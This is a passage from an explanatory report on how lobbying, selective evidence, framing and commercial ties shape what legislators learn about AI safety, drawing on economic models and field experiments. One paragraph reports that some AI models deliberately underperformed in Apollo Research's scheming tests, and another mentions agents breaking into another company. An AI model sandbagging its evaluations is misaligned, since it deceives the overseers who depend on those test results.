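The largest *N* that satisfies this condition is the greatest number of distinct messages the adviser can credibly send. When *b* = 0.1, two messages give 0.4 and three give 1.2, so the adviser can credibly send at most two. When *b* is 0.25 or more, even two messages fail the condition, and the aide learns nothing from the adviser.

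| Extra time the lobbyist wants | Distinct messages | Aide's typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 months | 7 | 0.6 months |
| 0.5 months | 3 | 1.3 months |
| 1 month | 2 | 1.8 months |
| 2.5 months or more | 1, which tells the aide nothing | 2.9 months |

The ranges are narrower for claims the lobbyist would rather not make. "Under three months" is more exact than "over three months", so an aide learns more when a company admits it needs little time than when it complains that it needs a lot. In *Cheap Talk*, a set of Stanford lecture slides on what companies tell investors, Smith gives "the project is going well" as an example of the loose phrasing the theory predicts.

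An aide who allows for the lobbyist's bias sets periods that are too long about as often as they are too short, and the lobbyist loses from the vagueness too. Smith shows that this changes when the decision-maker can only say yes or no. Suppose a member has to vote on an amendment that delays the audits by ten months, with no delay as the alternative. The delay is the better choice if developers need more than five months, but the lobbyist recommends it whenever they need more than four. Even a member who knows this does best to follow the recommendation, because developers need seven months on average when the lobbyist says yes. The delay then passes 60 times in 100, instead of the 50 in which it is the better choice. So a company's bias may do more damage in floor votes than in drafting, where an aide can adjust a number.

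This assumes that the aide knows how biased the lobbyist is. An aide who takes the lobbyist for a neutral expert will err in the company's favour every time. Sobel (2007) points out in *Signaling Games* that, however closely the two sides' interests match, the model always has a stable outcome in which the adviser's messages carry no information and nobody listens. An aide who has written off all lobbyists may therefore miss honest advice, and neither the aide nor the lobbyist can change this alone.

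### Choosing which studies to show

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most theories of direct communication into cheap talk and models in which advisers can withhold information but can't lie. Lobbyists communicate in both ways. They give assurances nobody can check and hand over studies an aide can look up. They would be foolish to misreport a study, but they can choose which ones to bring.

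Suppose ten equally good studies estimate how much a safeguard reduces harmful answers from an AI model. The true reduction is 50 per cent, and the studies' errors are unrelated and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The developer shows an office the three studies that found the largest reductions. On average, the top three of ten results lie 1.54, 1.00 and 0.66 standard deviations above the truth, so their mean is about 11 percentage points too high. The office hears that the safeguard cuts harmful answers by about 61 per cent, even though every study it sees is genuine.

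A legislator who knows that these are the best three of ten can subtract 1.07 standard deviations, which brings the estimate back to 50. The corrected estimate is more accurate than the average of three studies picked at random, with a typical error of about 0.42 standard deviations instead of 0.58, because the legislator also knows that the other seven results were lower. With all ten studies, the error would be 0.32.

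The correction is 0.55 standard deviations if the aide sees the best three of five studies, and 1.47 if the aide sees the best three of twenty. An aide who assumes there were five when there were twenty removes little more than a third of the exaggeration. Real studies also differ in quality, and a company may have good reasons to leave out a bad one. An aide who corrects for selection that didn't happen will underrate a safeguard that works.

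A company can also avoid learning facts it would want to hide. *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (Pei, 2015) extends the cheap-talk model by letting the adviser decide how much to learn before speaking, when learning more takes money or effort. An adviser who would withhold a detail has little reason to learn it. A developer that expects a test to embarrass it may not run the test, and then truthfully tell a legislator's office that it knows of no problem.

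### When silence is informative

In 1981 the economists Paul Milgrom and Sanford Grossman each explained why withholding evidence can backfire. Suppose every developer has a score from the same safety test and can prove it but can't forge it. A developer with the top score will publish it. Legislators can then infer that anyone who stays silent scored lower, so the developer with the next-best score does better by publishing too than by being grouped with the rest. The same reasoning applies to each developer in turn, until only the one with the worst score has nothing to gain by publishing. In theory, a legislator who assumes the worst about silence would learn every score without passing a law that requires disclosure.

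A legislator can infer a bad score from a company's silence only if they know that the score exists. If some developers never ran the test, a company withholding a bad score can look the same as one that has none. According to Sobel, the inference also requires both sides to agree on which information is good news. A legislator's office may not know whether a long list of discovered flaws indicates a dangerous model or a careful developer.

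Sobel also gives an example that shows a particular problem for AI safety. A pianist can prove that she has at least a certain level of skill by playing, but she can't prove that she is no better than that, because listeners may suspect she played badly on purpose. A developer usually wants to prove the second kind of claim, that its model can't help make a pathogen or break into a network. If the model fails a test of these abilities, the questions may have been poor, or the model may have underperformed on purpose, as several did in some of Apollo Research's scheming tests. Even an honest developer may therefore be unable to prove that its model lacks these abilities.

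### Free help

Lobbyists spend most of their time on legislators who already agree with them, which is odd if their job is to change minds. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) explains this by a shortage of staff time. A member cares about many subjects and can't work on all of them. A lobbyist who knows one subject well can supply analysis, draft text, speeches and news of how colleagues intend to vote. The member accepts this help, which Hall and Deardorff call a legislative subsidy, because it serves the member's own aims, and does more on that subject than the office could have managed alone.

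In the model, a lobbyist's subsidy can take two forms. If a lobbyist writes a speech that the member had already decided to give, the office saves some hours and can spend most of them on other priorities. But lobbyists more often offer something that the office must also work on, much like a grant that the recipient has to match. For example, a member who likes a lobbyist's idea for an amendment tells an assistant to drop everything and develop it. The assistant then spends more time on the amendment and usually less on something lower on the list. A large enough subsidy can still leave more time for everything, depending on how willing the member is to trade one subject for another.

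A member might want Congress to override state AI laws and also want strict audits of frontier developers, with one aide to handle both. If companies offer draft text and vote counts on preemption and nobody offers comparable help on audits, a year later the member may have a preemption bill with dozens of cosponsors and an audit bill that is still an outline. The member would not have changed position on either issue and could truthfully say that nobody applied pressure. Lawrence Lessig, a law professor and critic of money in politics, uses this theory to argue that legislators arrive with several causes and gradually spend more time on the ones that moneyed interests share, according to a summary in Marginal Revolution's *A model of political corruption* (2011). Hall and Deardorff are less hostile to lobbying but similarly conclude that unequal resources can leave the public badly represented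 even when no individual representative has done anything wrong.

The theory also predicts that, when offering help, lobbyists will favour their most productive allies, such as committee leaders, who have professional staff and some control over the agenda. Campaign donations play a modest part. They are typically too small to buy a vote, but a donor may find it easier to get a call returned, and can use the call to offer help. Anthropic's draft bill fits the pattern, since the company gave it to offices already working on the subject. Hall and Miler (2008) extend the model to oversight after a law passes, when lobbyists help like-minded legislators challenge an agency's decisions. If Congress told the Commerce Department to license evaluators, for example, companies could help friendly members question the rules.

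Hall and Deardorff expect lobbyists to try to change a legislator's position mainly when the legislator has no strong view, a public vote is likely, and its outcome is in doubt. They think these conditions rarely occur together. AI safety could be an exception, because few members have studied it and many probably have no strong view. Persuasion may therefore matter more here than on farm prices. Hall and Deardorff's article proposes a theory to explain earlier findings but doesn't include a new test of it. The theory would be hard to test on AI because offices don't record which bills they would have worked on if nobody had offered to help with a different one.

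### Which risks count as the subject

An adviser can also influence an office by choosing the topic of a conversation about AI safety. A company that trains its models on copyrighted books might prefer a hearing on human extinction to one on copyright. A company that gives its models away might prefer a hearing on jobs and competition with China. Either company could send witnesses who give accurate and complete testimony on its preferred subject.

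*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) shows how much framing can affect whether a reader accepts an argument. Lawmakers often hear that they must "future-proof" the law against AI. Dickinson, a law professor, argues that the future needs protection from the law, because legislatures tend to react to new technology with fear and then write rules that entrench large companies. He thinks that old general rules on fraud, contracts and compensation for harm can cope with most of what AI brings. His sections on AI technologies cover defamation by chatbots, liability for AI systems, and deepfakes and manipulative design. These examples suit his case because a court can order someone to pay for a defamatory statement after the event, whereas it could do little after an engineered pandemic, when no company could afford the damages. A reader who starts from chatbots that defame people could easily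 accept a conclusion that would look much weaker if the article had started from pathogens. There is no sign that Dickinson has a commercial motive, and he warns that companies like Google and Facebook will probably shape the rules meant to constrain them, but a lobbyist for Google could use the same framing.

Nobody has a good theory of when framing works. Hall and Deardorff call it a promising way to look at lobbying, but say it doesn't clearly predict why an opponent couldn't counter one frame with another. On AI, a frame may go unchallenged because an aide who has had only one briefing has no other list of risks to compare it with. Framing is also harder to correct for than selective evidence, because an aide can ask how many studies a lobbyist chose from, but there is no fixed number of risks to ask about.

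### Rivals, checks and reputation

To guard against these distortions, legislators can hear from the other side, check what an adviser says, and stop trusting people who mislead them. These methods work reasonably well on an ordinary tax bill, but less well when the question is what an AI model can do and the developer has most of the evidence.

Rival advisers help most when they know the same facts. In the models that Smith and Sobel review, a decision-maker can sometimes get the whole truth from two biased advisers, because a lie by one would conflict with the other's report and the decision-maker can respond in a way that neither likes. Lu (2017) found that the decision-maker can no longer get the whole truth this way after allowing for small errors in what the advisers observe. Their advice is still useful in his model, and the best advisers have small biases in opposite directions. But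 his advisers all observe the matter in question, whereas a developer may be the only one that has tested its model thoroughly before release. A competitor can offer an informed guess, but it probably shares some of the developer's errors. Safety groups have the opposite bias but mostly see the model after release. In Hall and Deardorff's theory, each side also spends its time on its own allies, so a member could hear a lot from one side and almost nothing from the other, even when both are equally active in Washington.

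Checking an adviser's claims depends on access. Outside researchers can test a model that a company sells, but they can't test a more capable one that it uses only internally unless the company lets them. They also can't see how many evaluations the company ran but didn't report, a number a legislator's office would need to correct for selective reporting. The Hugging Face attack was unusual because the agents broke into another company, and outside investigators later examined what they had done. If a similar failure stayed inside a developer's own systems, Congress might learn of it only if the company reported it.

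Reputation is probably the strongest protection in ordinary lobbying. Hall and Deardorff note that a lie can ruin a lobbyist on Capitol Hill and that even a reputation for shading the truth can reduce a lobbyist's access. A company that expects to lobby for decades has good reason to protect its name. But an office can't punish a deception until it discovers it, which is hard when the evidence is in the company's files. Leaving out a study is also easier to excuse than inventing one. And because House staff change jobs so often, the aide who heard a lobbyist's assurances may have left by the time they turn out to be wrong.

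The company with the evidence can also pull officials towards its own view, and they might let it because doing so can reduce their errors. In the cheap-talk example, an aide who lets the lobbyist choose the preparation period is always wrong by exactly one month, compared with a typical error of 1.8 months for an aide who listens to vague advice and decides alone. *Delegation and Lobbying* (Groll and O'Halloran, 2025) reviews research that applies similar reasoning to regulators. Agencies may become partly captured without anyone paying them, because industry shares more information with officials whose preferences are close to its own. A legislature may even do better by giving power to an official who leans towards industry, if the official learns enough to make up for the lean.

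This is a serious argument for letting developers help write the rules, but it depends on their bias being small. In the example, deferring to the lobbyist is worse than ignoring them once the company wants about 2.9 months more than it needs. An office usually can't tell whether the bias is that large, because it would need the company's evidence to measure it. The model also treats a period that is a month too long as equally bad as one that is a month too short. That may be fair for paperwork, but not if the extra month allows an unaudited AI system to cause a disaster.

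### Advisers with a cause

These models also apply to advisers who are not motivated by money. In the cheap-talk model, *b* is the distance between what the adviser wants and what the legislator would want with the same knowledge. A campaigner who believes that AI will probably kill everyone may want the strictest rule on offer, whatever a particular test shows. An aide would then learn as little about the test from the campaigner as from a company that opposes every rule, even if the campaigner is right about the danger.

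Safety advocates also choose their evidence. García Martínez recommended the Apollo study for briefing parliamentarians, and a study in which models behaved well would not have served her purpose. Philanthropists who pay for fellows on advanced AI provide a legislative subsidy much as a company does by supplying draft text, because both give staff more time for the subject the donor or company cares about. Hall and Deardorff expect public interest groups to work this way, and think they are often good at it because legislators and journalists trust their research more than a company's. Deborah Raji's objection to the funding network around Horizon was largely about framing, specifically which harms senators would discuss.

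Legislators can usually guess what a company wants from how it makes its money. It is harder for them to tell how much a foundation's commitments differ from their own, and people who sincerely believe in a cause may not think of themselves as biased. An aide might therefore sensibly discount a company's advice but accept a charity's at face value. But a safety group seldom has test results that nobody else can see. If it exaggerates what a published study found, a sceptical lobbyist can read the study and point out the exaggeration to the legislator's office.

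## What do experiments show about moving legislators with information?

A few political scientists have tested how legislators respond to advice by sending them emails, briefings and requests for meetings, randomly choosing who got which version. Legislators who accept a briefing probably already cared about the subject, so without randomization, a later difference between them and those who refused could come from that interest instead of the briefing. One such experiment was about AI, but none seems to have tested arguments about catastrophic risk.

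### Emails about AI

For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices in late 2021, inviting legislators to a webinar that December. Some emails told a story, others offered expert information with a fact sheet, and the rest only introduced the think tank and linked to its website. Each email also presented AI either as a contest over technology or as an ethical problem. One story was about growing competition between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software.

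Schiff and Schiff counted clicks on the links, registrations for the webinar, and attendance. Expert information produced 28 per cent more engagement than the bare introduction and stories produced 34 per cent more, though they treat the two as equally effective. The ethical framing did as well as the economic one. In a summary for general readers, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), they add that this was true of both parties.

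These are relative increases. If two offices in a hundred had responded to the bare introduction, a story would have raised that to about 2.7. Clicking also takes almost no effort, and the person who clicked may have been an intern. The experiment's strengths are that it covered nearly every state legislator in the country and had a preregistered analysis plan.

Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged more, so the emails helped less in the offices that most needed help. Offices in states that hadn't yet legislated on AI also engaged more. The emails went out about a year before ChatGPT, when a message about AI was still a novelty. Because 38 states passed AI laws in 2025, far fewer offices are now new to the subject, and the same email might have less effect.

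Stories worked as well as expert information, which is mixed news for safety advocates. In 2021 they had no equivalent of the Williams case, in which a named person had already been harmed. The attack on Hugging Face gives them something closer to one. But a story can help a weak argument as easily as a strong one, and a lobbyist with a story about a start-up overwhelmed by paperwork could presumably do just as well.

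Newer studies of officials' views on AI are mostly surveys, which record opinions without testing what would change them. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) draws on surveys from 2022 and 2023. In the earlier work it reviews, elite groups such as chief executives, academics and policymakers worried about misinformation, inaccuracy and cybersecurity, while AI researchers gave non-negligible odds to extremely bad outcomes. Advocates who talk about extinction are therefore raising a danger that wasn't among many officials' main concerns. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff write in *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2025) that early AI policymaking in the United States appeared bipartisan. If the subject becomes more partisan, the finding that both parties responded alike in 2021 may not hold.

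### Briefings in a state capitol

Zelizer (2018), in *Legislating while Learning*, measured an outcome closer to a decision than a click is. He worked for the Veterans Caucus of a Southern state legislature that he doesn't name, and gave the briefings himself, as he recounts in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*. The experiment covered 16 bills on veterans' affairs and 76 of the 99 members of the lower house. For each member he picked four bills at random and explained in a private meeting what problem each addressed, what it would cost and how it would change the law. The printed summary he handed over named each bill's sponsors, but he didn't discuss what other politicians or interest groups thought of it. All 76 agreed to meet, and he briefed 74 of them in person within three weeks.

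Members cosponsored 13.5 per cent of the bills they had been briefed on and 8.1 per cent of the others. After adjusting for differences between bills and between members, the gap was 5.0 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 8.4. That is a large effect for a single conversation, though the baseline rate was low.

One bill turned out to have a serious drafting error, which the sponsor corrected only after the briefings. Among unbriefed members, 78 per cent cosponsored the bill and 93 per cent voted for it. Briefed members were about 16 points less likely to cosponsor it and about 17 points less likely to vote for it. Zelizer hadn't planned to study this bill and noticed it only afterwards, and with only 76 legislators the gap in cosponsorship could easily be chance. Still, this is one of the few pieces of evidence that information changed a recorded vote, and here it made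 members more cautious about a flawed bill.

The briefings hardly affected members who rarely backed the sponsor's other bills. Among members with an average record of backing them, 10.7 per cent cosponsored after a briefing, compared with 5.1 per cent without one, and the gap was wider among closer allies. So the information mostly helped members act on sympathies they already had. This fits Hall and Deardorff's theory that outside help subsidises allies, and it means that well-informed legislators may end up further apart than badly informed ones. In a separate experiment, Zelizer found that group deliberation seemed to reduce the partisan divide in support for bills. If that is right, a House task force or caucus whose members argue with each other may narrow that divide in a way that private briefings can't.

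He also checked whether the briefings worked only by telling members that the bills existed. Every member presumably already knows about a bill that reaches a floor vote, so if awareness explained the result, the briefings should have had less effect on those bills. The effect was about the same, 5.8 points for bills that reached the floor and 5.2 for the rest.

Veterans' affairs is an unusually easy subject, however. Only one of the 16 bills drew any floor votes against it. None of the state's 579 registered lobbyists represented veterans, and the legislature had no veterans committee, having abolished a joint one a few years earlier. The median House member cosponsored 12.5 per cent of veterans bills in the committee's last session and 4.7 per cent in the next. Cosponsorship of other bills did not fall in this way. These figures come from records rather than an experiment, but they suggest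 that members take fewer positions when an expert body closes, as the Office of Technology Assessment did in 1995. They also suggest that Zelizer's briefings filled a gap that might not exist on a subject with more lobbyists.

### The same facts from a lobbyist

*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023), published a year later, reports four experiments on whether a lobbyist could do the same. They took place in two states between 2016 and 2018, each with someone who was already lobbying on the subject.

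| Experiment | Who lobbied | How | Legislators in the study | Measure of support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Southern state | A disabled veteran who campaigned for other veterans | Face to face | 81 | Cosponsoring |
| 2, Northeastern state | A private college's own lobbyist | Emailed research sheet | 210 | Tweeting |
| 3, same state, a year later | The same lobbyist | Email and post | 206 | Tweeting |
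| 4, same state | The president of a college trade association | Email | 196 | Tweeting |

None of these experiments found a detectable effect on legislators. In the first three, support was one to three points lower where the lobbyist had supplied information about a bill or programme than where he hadn't, a difference too small to mean much. In the second and third, the college's lobbyist asked every legislator to tweet, so the comparison measures only the effect of adding the research sheet. In the fourth, the trade association's president did not contact the comparison group, and nobody in either group tweeted.

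In the first experiment, a legislative staffer, the same one as the year before, also gave the same information to a different random set of members. Those members supported the bills over 10 points more often, but by chance the staffer had drawn two bills that were popular anyway. After correcting for this, Camp and colleagues estimated the effect at four points. They suggest that nonpartisan staff are more credible than outside advocates.

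The comparison is between one staffer and one advocate, so it may partly reflect differences between the two people. The staffer had met most of these legislators for the same purpose the year before, and could also have been better at explaining bills. The advocate's group was also small. He had 24 legislators to brief on four bills each, which makes 96 chances for a cosponsorship. If about 15 per cent of those succeeded, the margin of error would be roughly seven points either way, which could hide an effect as large as the staffer's.

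The other three experiments covered more people but used a weak measure. Legislators seldom tweeted about the college budget (2.4 per cent did so without having had a research sheet in either year), so there was little tweeting for a sheet to influence. The lobbying also came late, when most of the details were settled. Camp and colleagues say that lobbyists may matter more earlier, when offices are choosing which subjects to work on and what a bill should contain. Counting tweets or cosponsors would not have detected the effect of Anthropic's draft bill on the text of other offices' bills.

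### Matching offices with researchers

Only one of these information experiments took place in Congress, and it gave offices a say in what they learned. For *Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved* (2021), Crowley, Scott and colleagues enrolled 96 congressional offices and 226 researchers in 2019. Programme staff asked aides what they wanted to know about child and family policy, found researchers who worked on it, trained those researchers in how Congress operates and in the rules on lobbying, and then set up meetings. In the comparison group, offices got publicly available research materials and researchers got standard training.

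After about six months, aides in the programme valued research for understanding issues 7 per cent more than the comparison group did. They didn't value it more for directly shaping policy, or for defending or attacking existing proposals. Over a similar period, the 96 offices introduced 405 bills on children and families, of which 108 contained some research language. The share of offices that wrote at least one bill with research language was about 23 per cent higher in the programme than in the comparison group. The programme didn't change how likely offices were to introduce a child or family bill.

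The increase in research language may not mean that bills made more use of evidence, because Crowley and colleagues counted a bill whether it cited findings or only called for a study. By that standard, a bill telling an agency to report on AI safety would count the same as one that set audit rules based on test results. Crowley and Scott (2023), in *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together*, agree that the presence of research terms isn't enough and distinguish bills that refer to a study design, such as a randomised trial. Members also introduce many bills that never advance. The team that ran the programme evaluated it, so it had a stake in the result.

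The programme's effect on the researchers may be as useful as its effect on the offices. Over the trial, researchers who had only the standard training lost touch with policymakers, came to see less value in the contact and knew less about the lobbying rules. Those in the programme kept up their contacts and learned more about the rules. House aides change jobs so often that an office's link to a researcher lasts only if the researcher is willing to start again with the next aide.

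### Two parties, two sets of studies

Researchers who bring evidence to a legislator's office may also find that the other party relies on different research. *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, April 2025) traced the scientific papers cited in 49,345 congressional committee reports and hearing documents and in 191,118 documents from 121 think tanks with a clear ideological leaning.

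Documents from Democratic-controlled committees were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from Republican-controlled committees. When control of a committee passed from Republicans to Democrats, it cited about 196 more papers in the following two years. Left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to cite science as right-leaning ones.

The two sides also had only 5 to 6 per cent of their cited papers in common, about half of what chance would produce. This is partly because the parties care about different issues, but the gap was about as large when Furnas and colleagues compared documents with nearly identical titles. For instance, two think tanks on opposite sides wrote about the minimum wage and cited 62 papers between them, but shared only one. One wrote about who gains from a higher minimum wage and the other almost entirely about lost jobs. Each could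 give its readers half of the subject without misquoting anything. Economists would call this selective evidence, except that neither side needs to have hidden the other papers.

To find out why, they surveyed about 3,500 people who work in and around government, including congressional aides, officials, lobbyists, judges and political journalists.

| Share who | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
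| Trust scientists, at least partly, to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge | 96.0% | 63.7% |
| Trust them completely to do so | 44.1% | 9.9% |
| Call the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine very trustworthy | 61.2% | 22.8% |
| Call the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) very trustworthy | 40.7% | 8.2% |

AAAS also places fellows in Senate offices, some of whom work on AI, so a Republican senator's aides may have doubts about the organization sponsoring a specialist in their own office.

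The study is based on records, so it can't show that trust causes the difference in citations. A citation doesn't show that a legislator was persuaded, and many of the committee documents are transcripts and witness statements, where the citations come from witnesses the chair picked. The study also leaves out think tanks without an ideological leaning, and several of the institutions that brief Congress on AI would describe themselves that way. Furnas and colleagues checked whether Republicans made up the difference by hearing more witnesses who didn't come from universities or research bodies, and found no sign that they did. Their funders include Data for Progress and Tides Advocacy, both on the left, but the data are public, so others can repeat the counts.

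The kind of evidence that gets legislators' attention may also depend on their party. Purtle, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data*, sent state legislators material on childhood adversity and found that the effect of adding cost figures or local data varied by party. The AI emails of 2021, by contrast, worked about equally well in both parties. One possible reason is that child maltreatment is an older subject on which the parties had already taken sides over spending.

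### Donors, dinners and old colleagues

Most lobbying takes place between people who already know each other, and money can help with the introduction. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) reports the best-known test of whether donations help people get meetings. CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group, wanted support for a bill to ban a chemical. It asked the offices of 191 House members from one party, none of whom had yet cosponsored the bill, to meet about a dozen supporters in the district. All the supporters had donated to political campaigns, but the group told only a randomly chosen set of offices that they were donors.

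When the office knew that the visitors were donors, senior policymakers made themselves available three to four times more often. Kalla and Broockman point out elsewhere that none of the visitors was well known or gave to super PACs, so they expect large donors to get in even more easily. A member might also welcome people who have given to other campaigns because they might give to the member's own, or at least not to an opponent's.

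The experiment had one liberal group approach one party about one bill, and it measured access, which is usually necessary for influence but doesn't guarantee it. Kalla and Broockman also concede that an office might have read the mention of donations as a sign that the group cared more about the bill. But a group whose members can't afford to donate couldn't have sent that signal. Given how much AI companies and safety groups now spend on elections, it is reasonable to expect that both can get a meeting with a senior person more easily than a consumer group can.

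The location of a meeting may also matter. Camp and colleagues describe an experiment by Grose and others in which lobbyists changed legislators' public positions on an education budget item by about 12 points when they took the legislators' aides to dinner, but not when they made their case in the capitol. This gives some support to the worry about the ITI Institute's dinners for aides in Austin, though the experiment covered only one budget item.

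An aide who hears mostly from one side can also misjudge what voters want. In *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes (2019) asked senior congressional aides to estimate their constituents' opinions and compared the estimates with actual opinion. The aides erred in a consistent direction, and those who relied more on conservative and business groups for information made larger errors. Aides also tended to assume that constituents agreed with them. The link with business groups is a correlation, and aides who lean conservative may simply prefer those groups. But aides can correct the error if they are given the figures. In 2008 researchers surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the governor's spending plans and gave a random half of the state's legislators the results for their districts. Those legislators were much more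 likely to vote the way their constituents wanted.

The economists Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen found in *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012) that when a US senator left office, lobbyists who had once worked for that senator immediately lost 24 per cent of their income and didn't recover it. The loss was larger when the senator had been senior or sat on powerful committees. The lobbyists still knew just as much about policy, so clients had apparently been paying partly for the connection. The other 76 per cent could be payment for expertise, or for connections to other people.

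Marianne Bertrand, Matilde Bombardini and Francesco Trebbi (2014), in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, found evidence that both connections and expertise matter in lobbying. When a politician moved to a new committee, lobbyists with ties to that politician tended to start lobbying on the new committee's subjects, which is hard to explain if they were selling knowledge of the old ones. Politicians of both parties also listened to a group of specialists. But connections earned lobbyists extra pay more consistently than expertise did.

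Both studies cover lobbying as a whole, before AI lobbying was a separate business. Committee chairs will change in January, and if a new chair's former aides start lobbying on AI soon afterwards, that will closely resemble what Bertrand and her colleagues described. Frontier developers have some knowledge that nobody else has, so expertise could be worth more in lobbying on AI than on most subjects, but nobody appears to have tested this.

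### What carries over to AI safety

None of these researchers followed one message from an email to a vote. This matters because an office that clicks on a story about AI may never agree to a meeting, and a member who cosponsors an incident reporting bill can still vote to override state laws. There is also less evidence on more serious decisions. The experiments cover thousands of emails but very few votes, and those votes concern a flawed veterans' bill and a state budget. Advocates' tallies don't fill the gap because they have no comparison group.

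Who brings the information probably matters a good deal. If the first of the four lobbying experiments is right, legislators took the same facts more seriously from a staffer than from an advocate, and a fellow in a Senate office is much more like the staffer. This helps explain why funders who want to be heard pay for people inside offices as well as groups that visit them. It also strengthens the case for telling members who pays a fellow's salary, since they may be giving the fellow's advice the extra credit they give neutral staff. But Zelizer's staffer worked for a bipartisan caucus and kept to technical facts, so a fellow who argued for a licensing system might lose the advantage.

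If briefings worked in the House of Representatives as they did in that state capitol, briefing all 435 voting members on a bill would add roughly 22 cosponsors. One person working at his pace would need about 18 weeks to do it. Both figures are optimistic, because he spoke to the legislators themselves, while in Congress the briefing would usually go to an aide who then has to pass it on. Most of the 22 would also be members who already leaned that way. Their support could get a bill noticed, but the briefings wouldn't do much to win over a chair who thinks the danger is a hoax, or the Republicans needed to reach the Senate's 60-vote threshold.

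Zelizer's legislators also heard only one account of each bill. A member deciding on the FRONTIER Act will hear from safety groups, AI companies' lobbyists, and colleagues who disagree with each other about state laws. A briefing that adds five points when unopposed might add nothing if a lobbyist comes by the next day with different studies. Or it might have a larger effect than usual, if members are confused and badly want a neutral source. Researchers could test this by giving legislators two opposing briefings on the same AI bill, but nobody seems to have done so.

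## Have commercial ties distorted what lawmakers heard about AI safety?

Critics accuse AI companies of misleading lawmakers in two opposite ways. One charge is that developers exaggerate catastrophic risk to get expensive rules that they can afford and smaller rivals can't. The other is that developers and their investors downplay the danger, or overstate the cost of dealing with it, so that governments leave them alone.

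The older concern is that commercial ties lead to exaggeration. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and get it designed for their own benefit, which is the original meaning of regulatory capture. Dickinson applies this to technology companies. A badly designed rule can be worth a lot to a few large firms, while its cost is spread so thinly that hardly anyone else has a reason to fight it.

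The AI Now Institute accuses the industry of downplaying AI risks. By its account, the industry liked the government's approach to safety as long as company expertise guided it, and Anthropic and OpenAI signed testing agreements with the federal AI Safety Institute in August 2024. But when California considered binding rules on a narrow class of models that same summer, much of the industry fought them hard.

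Showing distortion requires evidence that an adviser with a commercial tie told lawmakers something false or one-sided, and that a lawmaker acted on it. An adviser with a stake may still give accurate advice, and a false claim may not persuade anyone. Many accusations about AI policy establish only the tie.

### Telling the two charges apart

A chief executive's warning to Congress is weak evidence, because someone exaggerating would use the same words as someone who believed it. More useful evidence comes from what a company does when a legislature is close to passing a law that would bind it.

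| Evidence | If a developer exaggerates to shut out rivals | If a developer plays the risk down to avoid rules |
|---|---|---|
| Its position on a binding bill | Supports it | Opposes it, or wants it voluntary |
| Which companies it wants covered | Small rivals as well as itself | As few as possible, with exemptions it can use |
| What it says in private | As keen on rules as in public | Less keen than in public |
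| When its warnings change | They get louder as it pulls ahead | They get quieter as a law gets closer |

A developer that sincerely fears its own technology would also support a strict bill, so support alone doesn't prove exaggeration. But it would have little reason to extend the rules to small firms whose models aren't dangerous. Different charges may also be true of different companies, or of the same company at different times.

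### The sponsor with a start-up

California state senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have required companies that spent more than $100 million training a model to test it and limit the risks they found, according to Fortune (2024). In the version the legislature passed, developers had to write a safety plan, hire an outside auditor, be able to shut the model down, and take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or damage of at least $500 million.

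Three outside groups promoted California's SB 1047 as its sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. They jointly published *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) when the bill failed. The Action Fund is the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, whose director, Dan Hendrycks, had co-founded a company called Gray Swan.

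Gray Swan offered tools for checking that AI models are safe, and the California AI bill would have created demand for such checks. In July 2024, the week Gray Swan launched publicly, Pirate Wires' *California's Controversial AI Bill* called this a possible conflict of interest. The article said that Wiener had contacted the Center about regulating AI and later asked the Action Fund to co-sponsor the bill, which the fund then effectively wrote. It also mentioned the Center's grants from Open Philanthropy. Pirate Wires had its own tie to the industry, since its founder, Mike Solana, was also an executive at Founders Fund, a venture capital firm that invests in AI.

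Gray Swan replied that it was not an auditing company, would not become one, and had a business model independent of the bill. That doesn't quite answer the charge, because a law that makes developers test their models would probably raise demand for testing tools, whoever does the audits. But the company also announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake and remain as an unpaid adviser. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that supported the bill, says he gave away about $20 million of equity in AI companies, but that value is hard to check because Gray Swan had only just launched.

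Hendrycks therefore had a real commercial tie until he ended it, and Wiener clearly acted on the group's advice, since its lobbying arm helped draft his bill. Hendrycks's critics objected to what he owned, but they don't seem to have identified anything untrue that he told legislators because of it. He kept backing the bill after he gave up the shares, and his Center had organised the 2023 statement on extinction risk more than a year before Gray Swan's launch. Both facts suggest that he believed what he said, although dropping the bill at that point would have seemed to confirm the accusation.

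Hendrycks was also safety adviser to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, as Semafor's *AI safety bill driven by fears Trump would reverse efforts to rein* (2024) pointed out while the bill was in the legislature. Musk endorsed SB 1047 that August. The law would have applied to xAI too, and Hendrycks took a one-dollar salary and no equity, according to SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025), a speaker's biography from an AI conference in Singapore. These facts weaken the suspicion of a commercial motive, which is that xAI was behind its competitors and would gain from a law that slowed everyone down.

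### The critic with a start-up

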